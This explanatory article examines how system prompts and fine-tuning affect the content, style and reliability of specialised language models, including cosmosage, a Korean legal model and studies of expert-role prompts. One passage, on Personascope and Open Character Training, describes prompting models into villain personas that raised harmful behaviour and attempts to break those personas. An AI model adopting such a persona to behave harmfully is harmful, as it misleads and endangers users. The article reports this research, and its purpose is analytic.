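# How system prompts change the content, style and reliability of answers from domain-specialised language models

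## What a system prompt is and how a specialised model is made

A system prompt is text that the deployer of a language model places before the user's message to govern every answer. The deployer may be a company, a hospital or a single researcher, and the user usually never sees the text. The prompt can specify the model's role, the audience, the length of the answer and what to do when no good answer is available. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Prompt engineering*, calls this text a "developer message". It usually contains an identity, instructions, some examples and, near the end, any background material the task needs. OpenAI's models give it priority over the user's message.

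A specialised model is a language model that has been trained further on texts or questions from one field, such as medicine, law or cosmology. A general model has not had this extra training. Whoever runs a specialised model can shape its answers through training, which changes the model itself, or through a system prompt, which changes only the model's input.

### One sequence, one token at a time

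A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Software builds this sequence by joining the system prompt, the user's message and the answer so far, in that order, with markers that show where each part begins and whose it is. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and publishes software for running them, explains that a chat model, like other language models of its type, only continues a sequence of tokens. The last marker marks the start of the assistant's turn, and without it some models continue writing the user's question. The markers differ between models, even between two trained from the same base model, and using the wrong set makes answers much worse.

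The second version of Cosmosage, a cosmology model that the physicist Tijmen de Haan developed in 2024, uses an especially plain format, with the system prompt, a label for the user, the question, and a label for the assistant all on one line. The sample code on the model's public description page, Hugging Face's *cosmosage v2*, uses a system prompt that states an expert role and the topics it covers. The prompt then sets the reader level ("Please assume the user is fluent in scientific terminology"), asks for complete answers, and ends with "If you do not know, say you do not know." De Haan pairs the same model with a different prompt on a second description page, Hugging Face's *cosmosage*, where the prompt asks for long answers with context and references.

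The model uses the joined sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, with lower values favouring them more. The two cosmosage pages use 0.7 and 0.4. Because the draw is random, the same prompt and question can produce different answers on different runs.

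Write *s* for the system prompt, *x* for the user's message and *y* for an answer of *T* tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid s, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the answer before position *t*. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) uses the same product, with one symbol for the whole prompt. The system prompt appears in every factor, so changing it can directly alter any token in the answer. It can also alter tokens indirectly, because a changed token becomes part of the context for every later one.

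For example, de Haan (2024), in *cosmosage*, asked ChatGPT and his own model, cosmosage, "What is 'stacking'?" ChatGPT described a machine-learning method that combines several predictive models. Cosmosage described the astronomer's practice of adding many images together to bring out a faint signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model has written "Stacking is a technique used in" and gives "machine" a probability of 0.7 and "astronomy" 0.1 as the next word. A system prompt that mentions cosmology could plausibly swap those probabilities, and the rest of the answer would follow from the word chosen.

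The general model in that example gained no knowledge from the prompt. It already had both meanings of the word in its parameters, the numbers learned in training, which a prompt does not change. In their survey *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2025) write prompting as $y = M([p, x]; \theta)$, where *M* is the model, *p* the prompt, *x* the input, *y* the output and θ the fixed parameters. They conclude that prompting mainly activates knowledge the model already has.

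The exception is a prompt that contains facts. A deployer can paste in a table of measurements or a paper that a search has just retrieved, and the model can then use it. *Beyond Elicitation* (2025) bases a method on supplying facts in the prompt, arguing that rewording a prompt only draws out what the model has already learned. Facts supplied this way are available only while the text is in the sequence, and they do not change the model's parameters.

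System prompts can also change a model's internal computation. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the internal activity of 17 general models with and without various system prompts. These models pass their input through a stack of layers. Prompts that stated a role measurably changed the activity in about half of the layers on average, format instructions in nearly as many, and minimal prompts in hardly any. This is evidence that a stated role changes much of the computation, but not that it improves the answers.

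### How cosmosage learned its field

Lasting knowledge of a field has to come from training. De Haan started from small open models of seven to eight billion parameters, first Mistral-7B and later two versions of Meta's Llama. These were base models, which can continue a text but have had no training as assistants. He then trained them in two stages.

The first stage, continued pretraining, trains the model further to predict the next word in the field's documents. De Haan collected open-access textbooks, lecture notes and papers. He chose the papers partly by search and partly by cosmologists' votes on a paper-recommendation site he ran. Software converted the PDFs to plain text, and he removed repeated and garbled passages. For a later version, he also deleted the small share of paragraphs that the base model predicted worst, since these are often scanning errors.

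Training repeats one step a very large number of times over three passes through this corpus. The model assigns probabilities to the next word, a loss function scores the probability it gave to the word that comes next in the text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower that loss. In a January 2024 talk on an early version, de Haan used the example "this workshop is very engaging". If the model gives "engaging" a probability of 6% after the first four words, the loss is −log₁₀ 0.06, or 1.22. At a probability of 50%, it would be 0.30. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, and de Haan warned that next-word training favours plausible text over accurate text.

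After this stage the model has absorbed a lot of cosmology but still has no training in answering questions. The second stage, fine-tuning, supplies example questions and answers. Nobody had a million of these for cosmology, so de Haan had other language models write them:

1. He cut the source documents into overlapping segments of 1,800 characters.
2. A 34-billion-parameter general model, under a system prompt that gave it the role of a cosmology lecturer, wrote questions and answers from each segment. For variety, each request also contained one of 20 extra instructions, such as a request for "what-if" questions.
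3. A different general model, Mixtral, graded each answer from 0 to 100% against the source passage. De Haan used a second model because language models tend to overrate their own output.
4. Answers with 90% or more stayed. For the others Mixtral wrote a replacement, and if that also scored below 90% the pair went in the bin.

This left more than 1.3 million pairs. Mixtral, a language model, did the quality check, so errors it could not detect presumably entered the training data.

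Each training example was a triplet of system prompt, question and answer. The loss counts only the answer's tokens, with the system prompt and question serving as context. Fine-tuning therefore directly raises $p(y \mid s, x)$ for the example answers, and the model learns to answer questions when given a particular kind of system prompt. A developer can also leave the prompt out. De Haan supplemented the cosmology pairs with questions about the papers' titles and authors, summaries of the papers, and OpenHermes 2.5, a general collection of instructions and conversations. Training made two passes through this mixture.

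Specialisation slightly reduced cosmosage's general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, it scored 59.6%, while a general model with the same base and the same OpenHermes data but no cosmology data scored 63.6%. The gap is four percentage points, or about 6% in relative terms. On grade-school mathematics, cosmosage scored almost 11 points higher than the general model, but de Haan does not establish why.

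### The blind comparison

To test knowledge of cosmology, de Haan wrote fifteen questions, from layperson to professional level, and put them to cosmosage v3.1 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general assistant of the same size. Both models had the same system prompt explaining the cosmology context, so a difference between their answers reflects their training. The experiment cannot show how a different prompt would have changed either model's answers.

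Three judges compared the answers without knowing which model had produced which, and preferred cosmosage's 75.6% of the time. De Haan reports a p-value below 0.0002, meaning that so lopsided a result would be very unlikely if the judges had no real preference. I̶t̶

 rests on treating all 45 judgements as separate pieces of evidence. But the judges agreed unanimously on 14 of the 15 questions, so the second and third opinions added very little, and the real sample is closer to 15.

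The totals imply that cosmosage won 11 questions outright, lost three, and got one of three votes on the remaining question. Eleven of 15 is 73%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 89%. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. This interval includes 50%, the win rate expected if the two models were equally good. The result favours cosmosage, but the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

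On the question that split the judges, Llama's answer was longer and more complete but contained an invented claim, while cosmosage's was terse and accurate. If the arithmetic above is right, two of the three judges preferred Llama's answer.

Specialised models have since become much larger, are trained on more data and can write out their reasoning before answering. One example is AstroSage-70B, an astronomy model described in *AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025). It scored 89.0% on 3,846 multiple-choice questions, 6.5 points above the general Llama model of the same size and level with the leading general models of late 2025. With that many questions, the 95% interval is only about one point either way.

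### Content, style and reliability

A judge's overall preference combines three things that a system prompt can change and that a deployer will usually want to examine separately.

Content is the claims an answer includes and omits. Style is its wording, length and layout. Reliability covers accuracy (whether the claims are correct), calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right) and consistency (whether the substance stays the same across repeated runs or different prompts).

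The following two answers are constructed for illustration, and no model produced them. The question is "How fast is the universe expanding?" The first answer imagines a system prompt that asks for plain language:

Galaxies recede about 70 kilometres per second faster for every 3.26 million light-years of distance. Two good methods give slightly different values, about 67 and 73, and nobody is sure why.

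The second imagines a prompt that states an expert role and asks for precision:

> H₀ = 67.4 ± 0.5 km/s/Mpc. The Planck satellite established this value from supernovae, and it is not in serious dispute.

The answers differ in content because only the first mentions the disagreement and only the second names an instrument. They also differ in style, since the first uses everyday units and full sentences while the second uses a symbol and an error bar. The second answer is less reliable because Planck's figure comes from the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, not from supernovae, and the value is in dispute. The error bar makes the answer look more careful than it is. Consistency can't be measured from a single pair of answers because it requires repeated runs or reworded prompts.

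Real models make mistakes of this kind. In the January 2024 talk, de Haan showed an early cosmosage answer about the integrated Sachs–Wolfe effect, a change in the energy of ancient light as it crosses regions of changing gravity. The explanation was fluent, but it wrongly attributed the name to Penzias, Wilson, Ashtekar and Schutz instead of Sachs and Wolfe.

### Measuring calibration

Accuracy is easy to score when questions have known answers. Calibration also needs a confidence for each answer, either from the probabilities of its tokens or from a number that the model gives when asked. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort *N* answers into *B* groups by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

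$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group *b*, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}_b$ their average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 cosmology questions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 90%, and it gets 45 right, which is 75%. On the other 40 its average confidence is 60%, and it gets 26 right, which is 65%. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 points. The model is overconfident in the first group and slightly underconfident in the second. These errors don't cancel in the ECE because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap. They would partly cancel if we compared average confidence (78%) with overall accuracy (71%), which gives a gap of only 7 points.

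ECE depends somewhat on the number of groups, so two values are comparable only if the grouping is the same. A low ECE can also be misleading. If this model gave every answer a confidence of 71%, its ECE would be zero, but a reader couldn't tell the 29 wrong answers from the 71 right ones.

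## Training the specialised model with or without a system prompt

A developer who fine-tunes a model on a field's questions and answers can leave the system prompt out of the training examples, put the same prompt in all of them, or draw prompts from a varied set. Each example with a prompt is a triplet of system prompt, question and answer, as in cosmosage. Whoever deploys the model can choose whether to use a system prompt regardless of how the model was trained.

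With *s*, *x* and *y* again standing for prompt, question and answer, the three kinds of training minimise different losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{none}} = -\log p(y \mid x) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fixed}} = -\log p(y \mid s_0, x) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{varied}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \log p(y \mid s, x)$$

Here $s_0$ is the fixed prompt and *S* is the set of varied prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for task wording, between "single-template" and "multi-template" fine-tuning.

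Training without a system prompt teaches the model the new behaviour in response to the question alone. If the deployer adds a system prompt later, the model can rely only on its earlier training as a general assistant to follow it.

Training with a fixed prompt could make the new behaviour depend on that prompt's wording, so that the behaviour weakens when the deployer rewrites or removes the prompt. This dependence is sometimes useful. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) first trained a "soft" prompt, made of adjustable numbers instead of words, to capture the answer format of one task, and then fine-tuned the model with that prompt attached. When they removed the prompt for other tasks, the model lost much of its habit of answering in that format.

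Training with varied system prompts gives the model practice in answering well under any of them. But if the developer attaches prompts at random, the right answer never depends on the prompt, and the model may learn to ignore prompts altogether. To teach the model to follow prompts, the developer needs to include examples whose answers change with the prompt.

### A Korean legal model in six conditions

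In *LEGALMIDM*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) built LegalMidm, a specialised model for Korean law, from Mi:dm 2.0, an 11.5-billion-parameter model made by the telecoms company KT. They continued pretraining the model on legal and general text, then fine-tuned two versions, one on examples with a fixed system prompt and one on examples without a system prompt. They tested both versions, plus KT's general Mi:dm assistant, with and without the prompt.

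The long system prompt gives the model's name and its role as a legal research assistant, requires formal legal language, and forbids legal advice. It also tells the model to express uncertainty when unsure and to ask which jurisdiction applies if the user hasn't said.

The legal tests included drafting complaints and petitions, summarising judgments and answering questions, with 100 held-out examples per task and results averaged over three runs. GPT-4o scored the answers out of 10. A separate test used 117 questions about the model's name to measure how often it replied "Midm".

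| Fine-tuning | Prompt when answering | ROUGE-L | Judge's score | Gives its name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (general assistant) | No | 23.38 | 6.99 | not reported |
| None (general assistant) | Yes | 21.14 | 6.81 | 46.15% |
| With the prompt | No | 37.20 | 7.61 | not reported |
| With the prompt | Yes | 36.92 | 7.51 | 73.50% |
| Without a prompt | No | 37.32 | 7.65 | not reported |
| Without a prompt | Yes | 36.76 | 7.56 | 78.63% |

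ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has *L* words, the answer *n* and the reference *m*, the usual form of the score is

$$P = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and researchers often multiply it by 100. Take the reference "The court dismissed the appeal". The answer "The court allowed the appeal" shares four words of five with it and scores 80, although it states the opposite. "The appeal failed" is correct and scores 50. ROUGE-L is therefore a rough measure of legal quality, and it penalises any change of style that takes an answer away from the reference wording.

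Adding the prompt at inference lowered both scores in all three training conditions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conditions share the same questions and the same prompt. Even if the conditions were independent and the prompt had no effect, a given score would fall in all three by chance about one time in eight.

Jang and colleagues give no error bars, so judging whether the changes exceed noise requires assuming how much individual scores vary. If the averages cover the five text-producing tasks, as in the paper's main comparison, each rests on 500 questions. If adding the prompt changes the scores of individual answers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin on the average change is about 0.9 points either way. The fall from 37.32 to 36.76 is 0.56 points, which is inside that margin and would be distinguishable from noise only if the standard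 deviation were below about 6.4. The general assistant's fall of 2.24 points is probably real.

Even if the fall in scores is real, it doesn't necessarily mean the legal content got worse. The prompt asks for caveats and clarifying questions that the reference answers may not contain, and its ban on legal advice fits poorly with a request to draft a complaint. The judge's scores also fell, by about 0.1 out of 10 in the two legal versions, but the judge compared answers with the references too.

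Training with or without the system prompt made even less difference. When the prompt was in use, the version trained with it scored 0.16 points higher on ROUGE-L and 0.05 lower with the judge. It also did no worse when the prompt was absent, so these results give no sign that training with a fixed prompt made the legal skill dependent on it. Jang and colleagues did not try a reworded prompt, which would be a harder test.

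On identity, the percentages correspond to 92 correct replies out of 117 for the version trained without the prompt and 86 for the version trained with it. If we treat the two sets of replies as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about −6 to +16 percentage points. Both versions gave the name far more often than the general assistant did under the same prompt. The table has no results for either version tested without a prompt, so we can't tell how much the prompt itself contributed.

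Jang and colleagues trained the model without the system prompt and added it at inference. This approach seems sensible to copy, mainly because the deployer can then rewrite the prompt without retraining. Its scores were only slightly better.

### Forty-five prompts for a defence model

In *O_FT@EvalLLM2025*, Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues (2025) varied the system prompts in their training data. Their team, from the telecoms company Orange and the newspaper Ouest-France, specialised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B-Instruct in French defence matters. They worried that repetitive system prompts would condition the model too strongly, and wanted it to perform equally well under whatever prompt a user chose.

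The team wrote a small grammar that builds each prompt from one of nine openings and one of five continuations, giving 45 combinations. One opening is blank, and the others range from a plain assistant to a senior defence expert. Four continuations describe the expertise in varying detail, and the fifth is blank. Some prompts also included an instruction to respect any format the user requested. The team wrote the descriptions by hand, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite and enrich them, and attached the resulting prompts at random to the generated questions and answers.

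Rousseau and colleagues didn't test whether this worked. They report no scores under different system prompts, and none of the six models they submitted had a single fixed prompt for comparison. The models did improve on defence questions (the first version rose from 57.5% to 65.4% on 2,083 multiple-choice questions), but that gain could have come entirely from the questions and answers used in training.

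The best evidence on varied wording comes from general models and concerns the wording of tasks, not system prompts. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) reported that randomly varying the prompt during fine-tuning made models robust, even to prompts not seen in training. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) had less encouraging results in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, with either one wording or many per dataset, and tested them on 11 datasets from unfamiliar kinds of task.

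Training on varied wordings helped the small models most on the wordings they handled worst. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama, it raised ROUGE-L under the worst wording from 21.0 to 36.3. But across the methods tested, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40–57% of performance. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, several of the methods that varied the wording lowered the worst-case score. That model is the closest in size to Rousseau and colleagues' own, so their 45 variants may have protected it less than they hoped.

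Sadrieh and Štefánik also found that how the developer groups the examples matters. A model learns from one batch of examples at a time, and different wordings of the same example pushed 57–64% of the parameters in conflicting directions. Putting all the wordings of an example into one batch made the updates interfere. Using one wording per batch, and changing it between batches, gave the most reliable gains in the worst case. A developer who wants varied system prompts could try the same schedule without extra compute.

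### When short answers weaken obedience

A system prompt is useful only if the model still follows instructions, and specialisation can damage that ability. In an extreme case from 2022, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter general model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, answering only "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, 90% of its replies to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its replies to translation requests were too.

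Current models show a milder version of this problem. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three general assistants of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers, separately for energy engineering and biomedicine, which gave six specialised models. The biomedical facts came from articles published between May and August 2026, after the release of all three assistants. The example answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the assistants' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

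The models learned the facts, and they also learned to answer briefly. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, the median answer length, averaged over the six models, fell from 190 words to 20. Accuracy fell by an average of 44.9 points. In the worst case, SmolLM3-3B's accuracy on the biomedical questions rose by 21 points while its IFEval score dropped from 71% to 9%.

One IFEval task asks for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, urging them to vote. SmolLM3 originally wrote 155 words, all in lowercase. After fine-tuning, it wrote eight words and began with a capital letter: "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The pass rate fell by only 11 points on instructions about length but by 55 or more on those about structure or specific content, so brevity alone doesn't explain the failures.

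A developer could easily miss this decline in instruction following. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the average change was −0.4 points, because Shi and colleagues scored it from the probabilities of the answer options and the model didn't have to write anything. IFEval puts its instructions in the user's message, so it doesn't measure how well the model follows a system prompt. That ability would probably decline too, because the model receives the system prompt and the user's message in the same sequence of tokens.

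The remedy, InstructReplay, makes the model rehearse its old manner of answering while it learns the new facts. Before fine-tuning, the original assistant answers 9,600 general instructions once, and the developer saves the answers. Each training step then combines 32 examples from the field with 32 saved answers, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_D + \lambda \mathcal{L}_R$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the ordinary loss on the field's answers and λ is 0.25. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_R$, compares the model in training with the original at each token of the saved answers. It is an average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

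$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v p_0(v) \log \frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

in which $p_0(v)$ and $p_\theta(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the changed model give to token *v*. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they drift apart.

The average decline across five general benchmarks, including IFEval and MMLU, fell from 28.1 points to 2.4. Answers on IFEval returned to 85% of their original length, and the models learned as many new facts as they did with ordinary fine-tuning.

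The result depended mostly on which text the model rehearsed. Under the same penalty, its IFEval score fell 43.3 points when it rehearsed the field's short answers, 14.2 points when it rehearsed text it had generated outside the conversation format, and 2.6 points when it rehearsed its own answers to instructions. A simpler variant, which treats the saved answers as ordinary training examples and does not compute the divergence, lost 4.0 points. A developer who cannot compute the full penalty can therefore get most of the benefit by mixing such answers into the training data. However, the rehearsed instructions are similar in kind to the benchmarks, and Shi and colleagues did not test larger models.

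Specialisation doesn't always do this much harm. Rousseau and colleagues' first defence model, which was fine-tuned without continued pretraining, rose from 48.4% to 55.5% on the English IFEval. Its examples were more varied than Shi and colleagues', with summaries and titles as well as questions. Its answers averaged about 93 tokens, and it was trained at a lower learning rate, which means smaller adjustments at each step. Any of these might explain the difference.

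Continued pretraining did make the defence models worse at following instructions. General examples again helped, with 5,891 general instructions added to the fine-tuning data raising the French IFEval score from 41.3% to 53.6%. Outside testers still repeatedly complained to Rousseau and colleagues that the models' answers were too short.

### Prompting or fine-tuning for a manner of answering

Fine-tuning's power to change how a model answers is a problem when the change is accidental, but a deployer may also want to use it deliberately. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, tried to make general models answer in a conversational tone suitable for speech. They counted an answer as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease formula:

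$$206.8 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

When a detailed system prompt explained the Flesch readability score and asked for one above 60, 23.1% of answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama met the target, compared with 29.4% from GPT-4o-mini and 45.6% from GPT-4.1-mini. Fine-tuning on 9,000 examples raised all three above 97%. The fine-tuned models also had a short system prompt asking for a conversational tone, both in training and when answering, so the experiment compares a detailed prompt with fine-tuning plus a short prompt.

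The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the test favoured fine-tuning. Marquardt and Brule kept only training answers that scored at least 75 on the same formula, so the models learned from text selected for the quality the test measured. The prompt contained no example answers. The formula is also a poor measure of tone in a technical field, since raising the average word length from 1.5 to 1.8 syllables lowers the score by 25 points. One prompted answer from GPT-4.1-mini, three plain sentences on how software teams automate testing, scored 43 and counted as a failure.

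Their claim that 100 examples are enough also needs qualifying. Both OpenAI models passed 90% with that many, but the small Llama model did so with only three of 18 combinations of training settings, and with some its score barely changed. Restack, the company behind the study, sells software for deploying custom models.

In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite result with fictional and historical characters. They used a system prompt, example conversations or fine-tuning to give general models the identity of a character, such as the villain Voldemort. They then used thirty test items, scored by a model judge, to measure how firmly the model spoke as the character and how harmful its behaviour became. On GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, a two-sentence system prompt scored 0.99 out of 1 for firmness, against 0.72 for ordinary fine-tuning. The prompt also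 produced more harmful behaviour, scoring 0.64 against 0.41.

The prompt's wording affected the results, which is relevant to any system prompt that states a role. Four versions that told the model to stay in character scored between 0.91 and 0.99 for firmness. The sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" alone still scored 0.85, but the score for harmful behaviour dropped to 0.18. Naming a role was enough to change what the model called itself, but much of the change in behaviour depended on the instruction to answer in character. Firmness also varied by model under the system prompt, from 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B to only 0.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

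A reader commenting on the post objected that earlier work had found fine-tuning much more robust when users try to break the character, and asked whether model size explained the difference. That earlier work, *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), gave 11 personalities, such as sarcastic or poetic, to three general models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, then added instructions to drop any role-play. The system-prompted models often reverted to a generic assistant, while the fine-tuned ones kept the personality best on average.

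Model size is a plausible explanation, but the training also differed. Maiya and colleagues had a larger model answer under a system prompt describing the personality, and trained the small model to prefer those answers to the ones it gave without that prompt. They then trained it on 12,000 texts in which the model described itself or talked to itself in character. In effect, this built the system prompt's influence into the model's parameters, far more thoroughly than the narrow fine-tuning that Berczi and colleagues used.

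Berczi and colleagues also asked their models to step out of character, so the attack doesn't account for the difference between the studies. Model size also doesn't fully explain Maiya and colleagues' results. When a model judge compared prompted and fine-tuned answers for coherence, it chose the fine-tuned ones 89% of the time for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 56.5% for Gemma, the smallest of the three.

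The GPT-4.1 result still holds, but the objection makes it a poor basis for a general rule. The specialised legal, defence, engineering and biomedical models described above have between 3 and 12 billion parameters, which is much closer to the size of Maiya and colleagues' models than to a 70-billion-parameter Llama. A deployer who needs a model of that size to keep one manner of answering when users try to change it has better reason to train that manner in, with general instructions included in the training data, than to rely on the prompt alone.

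## Does telling the model it is an expert make it more accurate?

Many system prompts open with a role, such as "You are an expert cosmologist." The usual argument for this is that a language model's training text includes answers by experts and by people who are guessing, and the experts are right more often. If the role makes the model answer as an expert would, the model should be right more often too.

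One way to write the argument down is to treat the model as uncertain about what kind of author, *a*, is giving the answer:

$$p(y \mid s, x) \approx \sum_a p(a \mid s, x)\, p(y \mid a, x)$$

A role in the system prompt *s* changes the first factor, the weight on each kind of author. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts answer 80% of questions correctly and laypeople 50%. A model that weights the two equally gets 65% right, and a role that raises the expert's weight to 90% raises its accuracy to 77%. But an assistant's fine-tuning already teaches it to answer well. If fine-tuning has put the expert's weight at 95%, the model gets 78.5% right with no role, and raising the weight to 99% adds about one point. If telling the same model that it is a layperson reduces the expert's weight to 10%, its accuracy falls by 25.5 points to 53%.

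The formula is a simplification, and nobody has measured those weights. It predicts that expert roles will help modern assistants very little and that ignorant roles can hurt them a lot. Experiments have found roughly the same, though none of the models tested had special training in one field.

Developers have nevertheless recommended expert roles for years. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gives examples. Google's guide to its Vertex AI service listed assigning a role as a best practice, Anthropic's documentation had a template beginning "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's materials suggested "You are a world-class Python developer."

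### Early gains on reasoning puzzles

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) found some evidence for this advice in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. They gave Vicuna-13B, an early open assistant, a role before it answered MMLU questions. It did best as an expert in the exact subject, less well as an expert in the broader field, and worst as an expert in some other field. The neutral comparison prompts also stated a role, so the experiment showed that some roles work better than others, but not that having a role works better than having none.

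Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, compared roles with no role, using the version of ChatGPT current in mid-2023. They opened each conversation by giving the model a role, such as an excellent maths teacher, followed it with a reply in which the model accepted the role, and then asked the question. Accuracy rose on 10 of 12 reasoning tests. It went from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words.

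Expertise can't explain all of these gains, because some of the roles involved no expertise. For a puzzle about coin flips, Kong and colleagues told the model that it was a coin, and accuracy rose from 55.2% to 89.4%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, with no role, raised it to 98.8%. Kong and colleagues concluded that the role prompted the model to write out its reasoning. The largest gains came on puzzles where ChatGPT had not already been doing so.

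This explanation fits AQuA less well, because ChatGPT already wrote out its steps there and the explicit instruction barely helped. But AQuA has only 254 test questions, so the 95% interval on the 10-point gain extends about 8 or 9 points either way if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. On the two commonsense tests, which depend more on knowledge, the role added 2.7 points and 1.0 point.

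Many current models write out their reasoning without being told to, which removes the main benefit a role offered in 2023. Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote the Wharton study, told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that people had expected roles to help when language models first appeared, "but it matters less today."

### One-sentence roles on factual questions

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. The roles were 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend. A version of the paper updated in 2024 used nine open assistants of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The baseline was the question with no role.

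No role improved accuracy over that baseline by a statistically significant amount. Most made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy, particularly on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. None of the 162 roles had a significant effect on two Qwen models, of 7 and 72 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the better roles shared properties, such as a common name or a prompt that closely resembles the question. The correlations they found were mostly weak and differed between models.

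Basil and colleagues tested newer commercial models on harder questions. They used four models from OpenAI and two from Google, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions included all 198 from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65%. Another 300, on engineering, law and chemistry, came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

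On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly raised accuracy for any of the six models. On MMLU-Pro, five of the models also showed no significant gain, and accuracy fell significantly in nine comparisons. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved under five expert roles. The engineering expert role, for example, raised its accuracy by 8.9 points (95% interval 3.3 to 14.8). The model's successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain.

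On GPQA Diamond, Gemini 2.5 Flash unexpectedly gained 9.8 points when told that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up (p = 0.005). If the study made around 40 comparisons on this test, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low almost one time in five. Roles with little knowledge otherwise tended to reduce accuracy. A layperson, a young child and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese" all lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler role lowered accuracy for four of the six models.

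Two features of the Wharton experiment limit what writers of system prompts can learn from it. Every condition, including the baseline, used the same system prompt, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly," so the roles seem to have been in the user's message, and the baseline already contained some flattery. The intervals are also wide, at about six or seven points either way in the two examples above, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points on one model.

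Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, had a more precise test of the system prompt itself, though with only one model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Scientific Agents is a public library of 503 profiles, each a manual for working in one scientific or engineering profession. The median profile has about 2,500 words and covers the field's methods, software, common errors and reporting standards. Kassis gave the model five different system prompts and kept the user's message the same:

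| System prompt | Mean accuracy, nine tasks | Output tokens per answer | Cost per answer (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 72.7% | 1,360 | 0.54 |
| The profile's first sentence, stating the role | 72.5% | 1,547 | 0.61 |
| A long general guide to scientific rigour | 73.0% | 2,403 | 1.22 |
| A full profile from an unrelated field | 72.4% | 2,219 | 1.20 |
| The full matching profile | 72.1% | 2,390 | 1.27 |

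The accuracy column shows the equally weighted average across nine tasks in medicine, chemistry, climate science, laboratory protocols and other technical subjects. The tokens and costs are for SuperGPQA, the largest of the nine, which has graduate-level questions from 40 subfields.

Kassis drew 4,531 questions, repeated calls that failed for technical reasons, and kept the 4,488 questions for which the model returned an answer under all five prompts. Kassis graded the answers by fixed rules, so a more learned style could not raise the score. The one-sentence role scored 0.2 points below the baseline. The full profile scored 0.6 points below it, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2, so it is unlikely to give a useful average gain on these tasks.

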